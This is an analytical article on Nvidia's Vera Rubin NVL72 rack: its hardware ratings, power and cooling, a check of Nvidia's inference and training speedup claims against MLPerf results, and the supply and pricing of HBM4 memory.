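BlueField-4 offloads storage, security and network management from Vera. It can encrypt and decrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second, which matters to cloud companies whose customers share a network. It also runs a separate storage rack where operators can keep key-value caches on flash drives. Flash is slower than Vera's memory but much cheaper, so it suits caches for conversations that may not resume for hours. Nvidia claims that the storage rack can raise inference throughput by up to five times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

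In October, Nvidia lowered the rack's memory and NVLink figures but raised the figure for outside networking from 28.8 to 32.4 terabytes a second. The increase of 3.6 is exactly what 18 BlueField-4 chips, one for each compute tray, would add, so Nvidia may have changed what it counts rather than made the network faster.

The platform's other two chips are outside this rack. Spectrum-6 is an Ethernet switch that connects racks using built-in optics, and Groq 3 LPX is a separate rack of processors that speed up decode.

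### Trays, cooling and power

The compute trays have no internal cables, hoses or fans. Circuit boards carry the signals, so technicians have fewer parts to connect and fewer that can come loose. According to Wccftech, installing a tray now takes two hours instead of two days. The rack still uses copper for NVLink, through a backplane that the trays plug into. Ibarra and colleagues say the backplane caused many reliability problems when Nvidia introduced it with GB200, and they expect Rubin production to increase faster because Nvidia has since resolved them.

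Technicians can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running. The GPUs can also run health checks during normal work. In the previous system, these checks took a whole node offline for hours.

Liquid cools everything in the rack and can enter at up to 45°C. Outdoor air is nearly always cooler than that, so a data center can get rid of the heat with radiators and fans instead of chillers, which use a lot of electricity. Not every customer will save electricity this way, because most data centers have to cool several kinds of equipment. Ibarra and colleagues therefore assumed the same cooling overhead for Rubin as for Blackwell.

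Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for a rack of 72, including a share of the power for cooling and networking. But Nvidia assumes operators use MaxLPS, a power management system that it says can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget by running them at more efficient settings. If the estimate includes the full 40%, a site without MaxLPS would hold fewer than 29,000 GPUs and need about 250 kilowatts per rack.

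The processors alone use much of the rack's power. In its comparisons for the four-GPU version of Rubin, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU. At that rate, the GPUs in an NVL72 would draw 130 kilowatts, and the CPUs would add 9 to 16 kilowatts. For GB200, Sun gives a maximum of 2,700 watts per superchip, or 97 kilowatts for a rack of 36.

The rack's demand for power also changes quickly. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate and then wait for data in unison, so their power use rises and falls at the same time. A data center has to supply the peaks even if they last only a fraction of a second. Vera Rubin racks have capacitors that charge when demand is low and discharge when it is high. NVIDIA says the capacitors reduce 50-millisecond peaks by about 20% compared with its previous method. The rack can also shift power between its CPUs, GPUs and switches as their needs change.

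### The rack's totals

Most of Nvidia's figures for the rack, including the 3.6 exaflops for sparse inference, are one GPU's rating multiplied by 72. Each GPU is rated at 35 petaflops for dense computation, so the rack's total is 2.52 exaflops. The GPUs have 20.7 terabytes of memory in total, and the 36 CPUs have up to 54 terabytes.

The same method works for the two Blackwell racks. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives 10 petaflops for a Blackwell GPU, and Blackwell Ultra has 50% more. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) lists 192 gigabytes of memory for Blackwell and 288 gigabytes for Blackwell Ultra.

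| | GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 720 | 1,080 | 2,520 |
| GPU memory (terabytes) | 13.8 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| GPU memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 576 | 576 | 1,400 |
| NVLink bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 130 | 130 | 216 |
| CPU cores | 2,592 | 2,592 | 3,168 |
| Maximum CPU memory (terabytes) | 17 | 17 | 54 |

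Vera Rubin has 3.5 times the dense arithmetic throughput of GB200, but only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 1.7 times the NVLink bandwidth. It has no more GPU memory than GB300, although it has three times as much CPU memory. Customers whose GPUs spend most of their time reading weights from memory will therefore probably gain less from the hardware than those whose GPUs are busy with arithmetic.

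## How much faster is Rubin than Blackwell?

According to Nvidia, a Vera Rubin NVL72 can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 NVL72, at a tenth of the cost per token. Both claims are for Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. The hardware ratings in the table above all rose by much less. Nvidia also projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month would take 16,000 Rubin GPUs instead of 64,000 Blackwell GPUs.

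The baseline for all these claims is GB200, the first Blackwell rack. Blackwell Ultra has been on sale since 2025, so a comparison with GB300 would be more useful to someone buying racks today. Nvidia also advertises 35 times the throughput per megawatt, but that figure is for a system that includes racks of Groq processors, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Rubin.

### What the hardware ratings suggest

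At Rubin's launch, Kyle Aubrey, Nvidia's director of technical marketing, said the GPU had five times Blackwell's 4-bit inference throughput, 3.5 times its training throughput, 2.8 times its memory bandwidth and twice its NVLink bandwidth. The inference figure compares a sparse rating with a dense one. Nvidia has since lowered Rubin's memory and NVLink bandwidth, and the final specifications in ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reduce those two ratios to 2.4 and 1.7.

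Rubin's bandwidth ratios are the same against Blackwell Ultra as against Blackwell, and it is still 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. In dense 4-bit arithmetic it is 2.3 times as fast, down from 3.5 times against Blackwell, because Blackwell Ultra improved only the 4-bit rate. NVIDIA says 4-bit arithmetic ran twice as fast as 8-bit on Blackwell and three times as fast on Blackwell Ultra.

By the estimates in the previous section, the processors in a Vera Rubin rack also draw roughly 45% more power than those in a GB200 rack. Dense 4-bit arithmetic per watt is therefore about 2.4 times as high, and memory bandwidth per watt about 1.7 times as high. To produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt, a Vera Rubin rack would have to produce more than 14 times as many tokens as a GB200 rack.

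### How the gain can reach ten times

The gain can reach ten times because total output trades off against answer speed. Each round of decode produces one token for every user in the batch. In each round, the GPUs do some fixed work, such as reading the weights, and some work for each user, such as reading that user's key-value cache. If the operator promises faster answers, each round has to be shorter, but the fixed work takes as long as before, which leaves less time for the per-user work.

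Suppose an old system produces one token per user in each round, and a round takes 10 milliseconds of fixed work plus 0.1 milliseconds for each user. A new system is twice as fast at both, so it needs 5 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds for each user. If every user wants 50 tokens a second, each round can last 20 milliseconds. The old system has 10 milliseconds left after the fixed work, enough for 100 users, and produces 5,000 tokens a second. The new one has 15 milliseconds left, enough for 300 users, and produces 15,000 tokens a second, which is three times the throughput even though the system is only twice as fast.

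| Tokens a second for each user | Users, old system | Users, new system | Total tokens a second, old | Total tokens a second, new | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 1,900 | 9,000 | 19,000 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 100 | 300 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3 |
| 80 | 25 | 150 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 |
| 90 | 11 | 122 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 11 |

At a response speed of 100 tokens a second, the old system would spend the whole round on fixed work and couldn't serve anyone, while the new one would still produce 10,000 tokens a second in total. A vendor can therefore get almost any throughput ratio above two by choosing the response speed. But if both systems serve the same number of users, each user's answer always arrives exactly twice as fast on the new one.

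Memory capacity can have a similar effect. The 4-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes. Four GB200 GPUs have 768 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 268 for users' caches, while four Rubin GPUs have 1,152, which leaves 652. Rubin therefore has 2.4 times as much room for caches with only 1.5 times as much memory. The advantage shrinks if the operator spreads the model over a whole rack, because the weights then take up only a small share of the memory. Rubin has no such advantage over GB300, which has the same amount of memory per GPU.

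The footnotes to Nvidia's tenfold claims give neither the response speed nor the software versions. But Nvidia describes the workload behind the cost claim as "highly interactive", which suggests that it chose a response speed at which GB200 can serve few users. That can be a fair comparison for a company selling fast answers, but a company that processes documents overnight would see a gain much closer to the hardware ratios.

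### Inference measurements

The best-known measurements come from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the MLPerf Inference v6.1 results from September 2026, a Vera Rubin system with 72 GPUs was 95% faster than GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). This near doubling is in line with the hardware.

The same article reports that Nvidia's software improvements had raised performance by up to 1.6 times since the previous round. Comparing Rubin with an old GB200 result can therefore overstate its advantage over a GB200 running current software.

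A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, is closer to the work Nvidia has in mind. It uses coding and business tasks for AI agents. In the longer coding and workflow sessions, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark also tests whether the model still does its tasks correctly, so a company can't win by serving a faster but worse version.

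NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin and Blackwell systems on Kimi K3, a large open model, with each user getting at least 50 tokens a second. The Rubin result is provisional.

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 48 | 32 |
| Requests handled at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens a second for each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Total tokens a second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 60 | 100.9 |
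| Total tokens a second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |
| Wait for the first token, 90th percentile (seconds) | 2.3 | 4.7 |

Rubin produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as GB300, and 28 times as many per GPU. GB300 was handling only one request per GPU, while Rubin was handling 32. This resembles the bottom row of the hypothetical example, where the old system can barely meet the required speed.

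The comparison isn't quite even, because two differences favor Rubin. GB300 gave each user 56 tokens a second when the test required only 50, so it could probably have served more users at the required speed. Rubin's users also waited longer for an answer to begin.

The power figures may understate GB300's power use. They work out to 3.2 kilowatts per Rubin GPU but only 1.25 per GB300 GPU. The GB300 figure is surprisingly low, since the processors alone in the older GB200 can draw 1.35 kilowatts per GPU. If GB300 needed more than 60 kilowatts, Rubin's advantage per watt would be greater than 11 times.

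Software could also account for some of the gap. Nvidia credits several optimizations, including multi-token prediction, in which the system drafts several tokens and the model checks them together. When the drafted tokens are right, the GPU produces more than one token per read of the weights. Blackwell can use this method too, so it widens the gap only if GB300 ran without it or with a less efficient version. The footnote doesn't list the software used on either system.

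Nvidia reports that Rubin delivers 5 to 10 times Blackwell's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3 and two smaller models. With the same number of requests on both systems, each user's answer came 3 to 5 times as fast. This comparison depends less on the choice of response speed, but the gain is still larger than the 2.4-fold increase in memory bandwidth. Some of the difference may come from parts of the GPU that the headline ratings leave out. For example, Aubrey lists Rubin as computing the exponentials in softmax at two to four times Blackwell's rate, depending on the number format. NVLink 6's shorter delays should also help.

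In October, an Nvidia spokesperson claimed even higher multiples for Rubin, with 30 times the performance per watt of GB300 and 30 times as many tokens per dollar, according to TecStudio. The company pointed to two outside benchmarks for AI agents, SemiAnalysis's AgentX and Artificial Analysis's AgentPerf, and said all such tests had used production hardware with the lower bandwidth. GB300 is faster than GB200, so Rubin's advantage over GB300 should be less than ten times if everything else stayed the same. The higher figure must therefore reflect a different workload, response speed or software.

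An operator with a mixture of work will generally gain less than the average of the ratios. Suppose a data center spends half its power on slow jobs, where Rubin is twice as efficient, and half on fast ones, where it is ten times as efficient. On Rubin, the slow jobs would need 25% of the original power and the fast ones 5%. The total would be 30%, so the overall gain would be about 3.3 times, compared with an average ratio of 6.

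### Checking the training claim

Response speed doesn't matter in training, so Nvidia's claim that Rubin needs only a quarter as many GPUs is easier to check there. If 16,000 Rubin GPUs each ran at 35 petaflops for 30 days, they would perform about 1.45 × 10²⁷ operations. Real training runs achieve only part of this because GPUs wait for data and do work other than matrix multiplication. At 40% of the peak rate, a reasonable assumption for a large run, the total would be 5.8 × 10²⁶.

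Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token. Two are for running the model, and four are for calculating how to correct it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. The calculation is:

5.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 100 trillion tokens) ≈ 970 billion active parameters

Nvidia's hypothetical model would therefore use about a tenth of its 10 trillion parameters for each token. This is plausible, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models in the Endpoints tests, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, or 9%. If Nvidia assumed that only 5% were active, its GPUs would need to reach 21% of their peak rate.

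The claim probably depends on 4-bit training. Rubin's dense 8-bit rate is 17.5 petaflops, half its 4-bit rate, so training a model with 970 billion active parameters in 8-bit would require 80% of the peak rate, which few large training runs could come close to.

The 64,000 Blackwell GPUs have a peak of 10 petaflops each, which together allows 1.66 × 10²⁷ operations in a month. They would need to reach 35% of that peak to finish the same job. Rubin's higher arithmetic rating therefore accounts for a factor of 3.5 in Nvidia's fourfold gain, and the rest requires Rubin to achieve 40% of its peak where Blackwell achieves 35%.

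That improvement is believable, partly because a smaller cluster usually wastes less time on communication. In the June round of MLPerf Training, 8,192 GB300 GPUs finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes, according to NVIDIA. In the November round, 1,024 of them took 8.03 minutes. Eight times as many GPUs were only about four times as fast, even though the software may have improved between the rounds. A month-long run should scale better than a test of a few minutes, but it would still benefit from using 48,000 fewer GPUs.

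Rubin's advantage would be smaller if it were compared with GB300. In June, GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 at the same scale, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. At that rate, 40,000 GB300 GPUs could replace the 64,000 GPUs in Nvidia's example, and Rubin would reduce the number needed by a factor of 2.5 instead of four.

### Training measurements

MLPerf Training v6.1, published on November 16, 2026, included the first training results for Vera Rubin. The benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin with GB300 entries from the same round, using equal numbers of GPUs.

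| Test | Type of model or training | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense language model | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tuning of a dense model | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
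| DLRMv4 | Recommender system | 128 | 1.4 |

On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin took 4.14 minutes and GB300 took 8.03. The median gain over the seven tests was 1.5 times.

All seven results are below the 2.3-fold increase in dense 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia first used NVFP4 for MLPerf training in the v5.1 round, but 4-bit multiplication is only part of the work. If it took half the training time on GB300 and nothing else got faster, Rubin would be 1.4 times as fast overall. DeepSeek-V3 may gain more because it is the largest model in the table and sends tokens between experts, so it can also benefit from Rubin's faster NVLink. The reinforcement learning test involves generating answers as well as updating the model, so more steps can slow the system down.

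These results don't directly test Nvidia's claim of a fourfold gain over GB200. Multiplying Rubin's twofold gain over GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 by GB300's best gain over GB200, which is 1.6, gives 3.2. This estimate is optimistic because the 1.6 may come from a different test. The same calculation gives at most 2.2 to 2.6 for the other six tests. Nvidia's hypothetical model is about 15 times as large as DeepSeek-V3 and might benefit more from the new hardware, but Rubin has not yet shown a fourfold gain in these benchmarks.

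Rubin scaled well within the range Nvidia tested. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 time from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of about 97%. The largest Blackwell entries used ten times as many GPUs. One of them, a cluster of 10,240 GB300 GPUs, had the fastest DeepSeek-V3 time of the round, so Rubin took first place in only six of the seven tests.

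Rubin's lead over GB300 may grow as engineers learn to use the new chip. Nvidia has already rerun three of the tests with newer software, and Rubin finished each one faster. Blackwell's software is still improving too, but Nvidia has had longer to tune it, so there may be less left to gain.

Rubin's gains in training speed look ordinary compared with those of earlier generations. In the MLPerf Training v5.1 round, GB300 was more than four times as fast as Hopper at pretraining Llama 3.1 405B and nearly five times as fast at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sweeps MLPerf Training*. Those gains took about three years, equivalent to a speedup of 1.6 or 1.7 times a year. Rubin came about a year after GB300 and was 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

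## What does HBM4 memory add, and who can supply it?

Between March 2025 and October 2026, Nvidia gave four different figures for Rubin's memory bandwidth: 13, 20.5, 22 and finally 19.2 terabytes a second. All four were for eight stacks of HBM4 and differed only in how fast the memory would run. The three suppliers of HBM4 are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Their manufacturing affects both how fast each GPU is and how many GPUs Nvidia can sell.

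### How an HBM stack works

HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer grinds the DRAM dies thin, stacks them and joins them with through-silicon vias, tiny metal-filled holes that carry signals straight up and down. A base die at the bottom passes data between the DRAM and the GPU. The stack sits very close to the GPU on a shared layer of wiring, which has room for thousands of short connections, while a standard server memory module has only 64 for data.

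A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections, or pins, multiplied by the speed of each. According to Siemens (2026), HBM3E has 1,024 pins that typically run at 9.2 to 9.8 gigabits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second. HBM4 has 2,048 pins. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025 with speeds of up to 8 gigabits a second:

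2,048 pins × 8 gigabits a second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2 terabytes a second

Each HBM4 pin was therefore slower than a typical HBM3E pin, and the whole gain in bandwidth came from doubling the number of pins. The standard also doubled the independent channels in each stack to 32, so a GPU can fetch data from more places in a stack at once.

HBM4 doesn't necessarily hold more than HBM3E. Each of Rubin's eight stacks has 12 dies of 3 gigabytes, which makes 36 gigabytes per stack and 288 gigabytes in total. A 12-die HBM3E stack also holds 36 gigabytes, which is why Rubin has no more memory than Blackwell Ultra. The HBM4 standard allows stacks of up to 64 gigabytes, with 16 dies of 4 gigabytes each.

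The base die has changed more. In HBM3E it mostly passes signals through, according to an analysis by the research firm TrendForce, published by I-Connect007. In HBM4 it has twice as many pins to drive, so it needs fast, efficient transistors. Manufacturers optimize logic processes for such transistors and DRAM processes for storing charge. SK Hynix therefore has TSMC make its HBM4 base dies on a logic process, and Samsung makes them in its own chip foundry. Micron still uses its own memory factories for this generation. A logic base die can also take over some of the GPU's work, which makes custom memory such as Feynman's possible.

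### How bandwidth limits decode

On a busy GPU, the weights and key-value caches fill most of the memory, and the GPU must read them all in each round of decode. Rubin takes 15 milliseconds to read all 288 gigabytes at 19.2 terabytes a second, so no user can get more than about 67 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Blackwell Ultra reads the same amount at 8 terabytes a second, which limits each user to 28 tokens a second. Rubin's limit would be 76 at the 22 terabytes a second Nvidia once promised. Drafting several tokens at once can raise all of these limits.

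Larger batches let more users share each read of the weights, but each user's cache still has to be read separately. Rubin can do about 1,800 dense 4-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. That byte holds two weights, and each weight needs two operations per user, so about 450 users have to share each read before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In the earlier example, one user's 200,000-token conversation needed a 40-gigabyte cache. A Rubin GPU could hold only seven such caches, even with no room left for weights, so long conversations keep decode limited by memory.

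### Why Nvidia raised its target

Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks have 16,384 data pins in total, so each extra gigabit per second per pin adds about 2 terabytes per second to the GPU's memory bandwidth.

| Date | Specification | Gigabits a second per pin | Terabytes a second for eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | JEDEC's provisional agreement | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| March 2025 | Nvidia's first figure for Rubin | 6.4 | 13 |
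| April 2025 | JEDEC's published standard | 8 | 16.4 |
| September 2025 | Nvidia's revised figure | 10 | 20.5 |
| January 2026 | Nvidia's figure at Rubin's launch | 10.7 | 22 |
| October 2026 | Nvidia's production figure | 9.4 | 19.2 |

Nvidia's first bandwidth figure matches the memory speed that I-Connect007's *JEDEC Approaches Finalization of HBM4 Standard, Eyes Future Innovations* reported in 2024, when the committee was still discussing higher speeds. Nvidia later raised the figure to 20.5 terabytes a second, as SemiAnalysis noted at the time.

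Analysts attribute the increases to competition from AMD. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) linked Nvidia's request for 10 gigabits a second to AMD's coming Helios rack, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* gave the same explanation for the January increase. AMD had announced 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and 19.6 terabytes a second for its next GPU. That capacity equals twelve 36-gigabyte stacks, which would need only 6.4 gigabits a second per pin to reach AMD's bandwidth figure. With eight stacks, Nvidia needed 9.6 gigabits a second per pin to match it, so it had to ask its suppliers for much faster memory than AMD required.

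Nvidia would have had a reason to raise the target even without AMD. Rubin does 3.5 times as much dense 4-bit arithmetic as Blackwell, but 13 terabytes a second would have been only 1.6 times Blackwell's memory bandwidth, so the GPU would have spent even more of its decode time waiting for data.

### What the higher target did to supply

TrendForce (2026) reported that Nvidia raised its HBM4 speed requirement to more than 11 gigabits a second in the third quarter of 2025, slightly above the speed needed for 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth. The three suppliers had designed their first HBM4 for slower speeds, so they all had to change their designs and submit new samples. TrendForce expected mass production to start no earlier than the end of March 2026, partly because of these changes and partly because strong demand for Blackwell had led Nvidia to adjust Rubin's schedule.

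A higher speed requirement also reduces yield, the share of finished stacks that a supplier can sell, because stacks from the same production line vary in how fast they can run reliably. Suppose their top speeds follow a bell curve with an average of 10.5 gigabits a second and a standard deviation of 1. About 42% of stacks would meet a requirement of 10.7 gigabits a second, and 86% would meet a requirement of 9.4. Lowering the requirement from 10.7 to 9.4 would roughly double the number of usable stacks without any new factories.

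Nvidia was apparently considering slower memory well before it changed the published figures. In February 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Relax HBM4 Specs* relayed a ZDNet report that Samsung and SK Hynix faced capacity and yield limits, and that Nvidia might accept slower memory to get Rubin out on time.

Nvidia now lists memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second for each GPU. That is 13% below the launch figure, but 48% above Nvidia's first figure and 17% above what eight HBM4 stacks would deliver at JEDEC's original speed. It is slightly below the 19.6 terabytes a second that AMD had announced.

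The reason for the cut is still uncertain. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, describes the cut as forced, but PCWPlus points out that Nvidia has not said whether HBM4 production or supply was the cause. The February report makes memory yield a likely explanation, but it can't be the only one, because Nvidia lowered the NVLink speed in the same revision and NVLink doesn't depend on HBM. A limit on power or signal quality could have affected both.

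The eight-GPU board's new specifications point more clearly to slower memory. Its bandwidth of 130 terabytes a second is about 16.3 per GPU, or 7.9 gigabits a second per pin, almost exactly JEDEC's original speed. Nvidia may therefore be able to use stacks in this board that are too slow for the NVL72 rack. ServerNews reports that the board's memory capacity also fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes, or from 288 to about 256 gigabytes per GPU. Its training performance ratings fell 4% to 7%, according to PCWPlus.

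### SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK Hynix entered this generation as the market leader. Counterpoint estimated that it earned 57% of the industry's HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, against 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron (cited in Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin*). SK Hynix shipped samples of 12-layer HBM4 in March 2025 (James, 2025), a month before JEDEC published the standard. In January 2026 TrendForce expected it to keep a dominant share of that year's HBM supply because it had already secured contracts. Borecraft puts SK Hynix's share of Rubin's HBM4 at close to two-thirds, but this is only a rough guide because Borecraft is a commentary site.

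Samsung had fallen behind with HBM3E, which took much longer than SK Hynix's to pass Nvidia's tests. For HBM4, it chose more advanced processes for both parts of the stack. It makes the DRAM dies on its 1c process, a newer generation than its rivals use, and the base die in its own foundry. TrendForce thought this would allow higher speeds and make Samsung the most likely supplier to qualify first. But new DRAM processes usually have lower yields at first.

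Samsung announced on February 12, 2026, that it had begun mass-production shipments of HBM4. The next day TrendForce forecast that HBM4 validation would take until the second quarter, according to a headline carried by I-Connect007. Both may be right, because suppliers can start production before a customer finishes testing. A supplier's announcement of mass production therefore doesn't prove that Nvidia has approved the part. Samsung later said in its first-quarter results that it had begun volume sales of HBM4 for Vera Rubin, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

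Micron was the third company to announce volume production of HBM4. *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (NewMaxx, March 2026) relayed Micron's figures of 2.3 times the bandwidth and 20% better power efficiency. If Micron was comparing the new stacks with HBM3E at 1.2 terabytes a second, they run at about 10.8 gigabits a second per pin, enough for Nvidia's earlier target of 22 terabytes a second. Tom's Hardware had already reported that Micron was sampling parts in the 11-gigabit class but still preparing for volume production. Suppliers could evidently make some stacks this fast, but they may have had more trouble making enough of them.

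Samsung could overtake SK Hynix in HBM market share in 2027, according to a June forecast reported in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Chen also reports that market watchers expect Samsung to make more 1c DRAM for HBM4 while raising its prices. SK Hynix has since strengthened its own ties with Nvidia. In August, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reported that Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent group had agreed a $500 billion strategic partnership, under which the two companies would develop several configurations of HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E. That sum covers the whole partnership, so it gives little indication of how much memory Nvidia will buy in 2027 or at what price.

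### What the memory costs

Memory suppliers keep their contract prices private, so outsiders rely on estimates. In 2025 TrendForce expected HBM4 to cost over 30% more than HBM3E because it is harder to make. The investment firm Bernstein later forecast that HBM4 prices would triple to $53 a gigabyte and that the price of a Vera Rubin rack would reach $9.1 million, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*.

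At $53 a gigabyte, a 36-gigabyte stack costs about $1,900 and the memory for one GPU about $15,300. The memory for a rack costs $1.1 million, or 12% of Bernstein's price for the rack. At the earlier price, which was a third as high, it would have cost about $370,000. The shortage probably caused most of the increase, since manufacturing difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

### Is there enough HBM4?

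Each Vera Rubin NVL72 rack needs 576 HBM4 stacks. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which 박 converts into 576,000 stacks a month. Those stacks contain about 6.9 million DRAM dies, not counting any that fail during manufacturing. If SK Hynix supplies two-thirds of the stacks, it has to deliver about 384,000 working stacks a month, leaving 192,000 for Samsung and Micron.

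Suppliers don't publish their monthly HBM4 output, so it is hard to tell how far Nvidia could increase shipments before running out of memory. Suppliers have been able to support the current rate of shipments, perhaps with help from stacks that Nvidia stored before the racks were ready. But Nvidia can't count on all the remaining capacity, because AMD and other chip designers also need HBM.

Expanding HBM4 supply will be difficult. SK Hynix plans to double its memory production capacity over five years, or about 15% a year, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 '루빈' 전환에 삼성·하닉 성장 기회…중국 규제는 변수*. For Nvidia to double its rack shipments in one year, its suppliers would have to move capacity to HBM4 from other kinds of memory, improve their yields, or put less memory in each stack. In November, Counterpoint still listed memory bandwidth among Nvidia's likely supply constraints, along with packaging,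 networking and power, 권 reports.

Nvidia already asked Samsung and SK Hynix in the summer to supply a larger share of HBM4 in stacks of eight layers instead of 12, according to *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026). The 6.9 million dies in a month's racks could make 864,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for 50% more GPUs. Each stack would still have 2,048 pins, so its bandwidth could stay the same. But with 3-gigabyte dies, each GPU would have 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 288, leaving less room for users' caches.

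Shorter stacks are also easier to cool and assemble. If each layer had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, 92% of eight-layer stacks would succeed, compared with 89% of 12-layer ones. A stack that fails late is expensive because the manufacturer also loses the good dies in it. The change won't relieve the shortage immediately, though. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that the two suppliers aim to start volume shipments in the second quarter of 2027.

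### HBM4E and the memory for Rubin Ultra

HBM4E is a faster version of HBM4 that Nvidia originally chose for Rubin Ultra. Samsung began shipping 12-layer samples on May 29, 2026. Borecraft lists them with a speed of 16 gigabits a second per pin and a bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes a second, but with 2,048 pins, that bandwidth needs only 14 gigabits a second per pin. Samsung may have based its bandwidth rating on the lower speed, with 16 as the maximum. Borecraft lists SK Hynix's version at 4 terabytes a second.

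Eight HBM4E stacks would give a GPU roughly 29 to 32 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, at least 50% more than Rubin has now. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reported in June that Nvidia already had Samsung's HBM4E samples, though samples are a long way from volume production. It also reported that the companies were discussing supply and future memory up to HBM5.

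By August Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra with different memory, including eight-layer HBM4E and ordinary HBM4, according to a report by The Information that 권 relays. It reportedly did so because of doubts about whether suppliers could make enough 12-layer HBM4E and whether it would pass validation with good yields. Some samples had 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory, which, with eight stacks per GPU, would mean eight layers of 3-gigabyte or 4-gigabyte dies in each stack. Nvidia had originally promised up to a terabyte for Rubin Ultra, though for a package with four GPU dies.

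Later that month, *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* (Shaik, 2026) reported that Rubin Ultra would use a custom memory called NVHBM. Nvidia had not settled the final specifications when 권 described the tests, so the reports could refer to different versions. The choice between HBM4 and HBM4E will make a large difference to customers, because with eight stacks of ordinary HBM4 at today's speed, Rubin Ultra would have no more memory bandwidth than the Rubin GPUs already on sale.

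## Why build separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers?

HBM4 is expensive and scarce, yet a GPU reading a long prompt leaves most of its memory bandwidth idle. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a cheaper chip without HBM for reading prompts (prefill). Six months later, it withdrew that chip and introduced one for writing answers (decode), the Groq 3 LPU, which it sells in a rack called LPX.

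### Operations per byte

Arithmetic throughput limits a Rubin GPU's speed when a job needs more than about 1,800 dense 4-bit operations per byte of memory traffic, and memory bandwidth limits it below that threshold.

Suppose a user sends a 100,000-token prompt to a model with 100 billion parameters. The 4-bit weights take up 50 gigabytes, and the key-value cache, at 200 kilobytes per token, takes up another 20 gigabytes. Each token needs 200 billion operations for the weights. In attention, the GPU also compares each token with all the earlier ones, and each comparison might take 3 million operations across all the layers.

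| | Reading the whole prompt | Writing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for the weights | 20 million billion | 200 billion |
| Operations for attention | 15 million billion | 300 billion |
| Data read or written (gigabytes) | 70 | 70 |
| Operations per byte | 500,000 | 7 |
| Time for the arithmetic on one Rubin GPU | 1 second | 14 microseconds |
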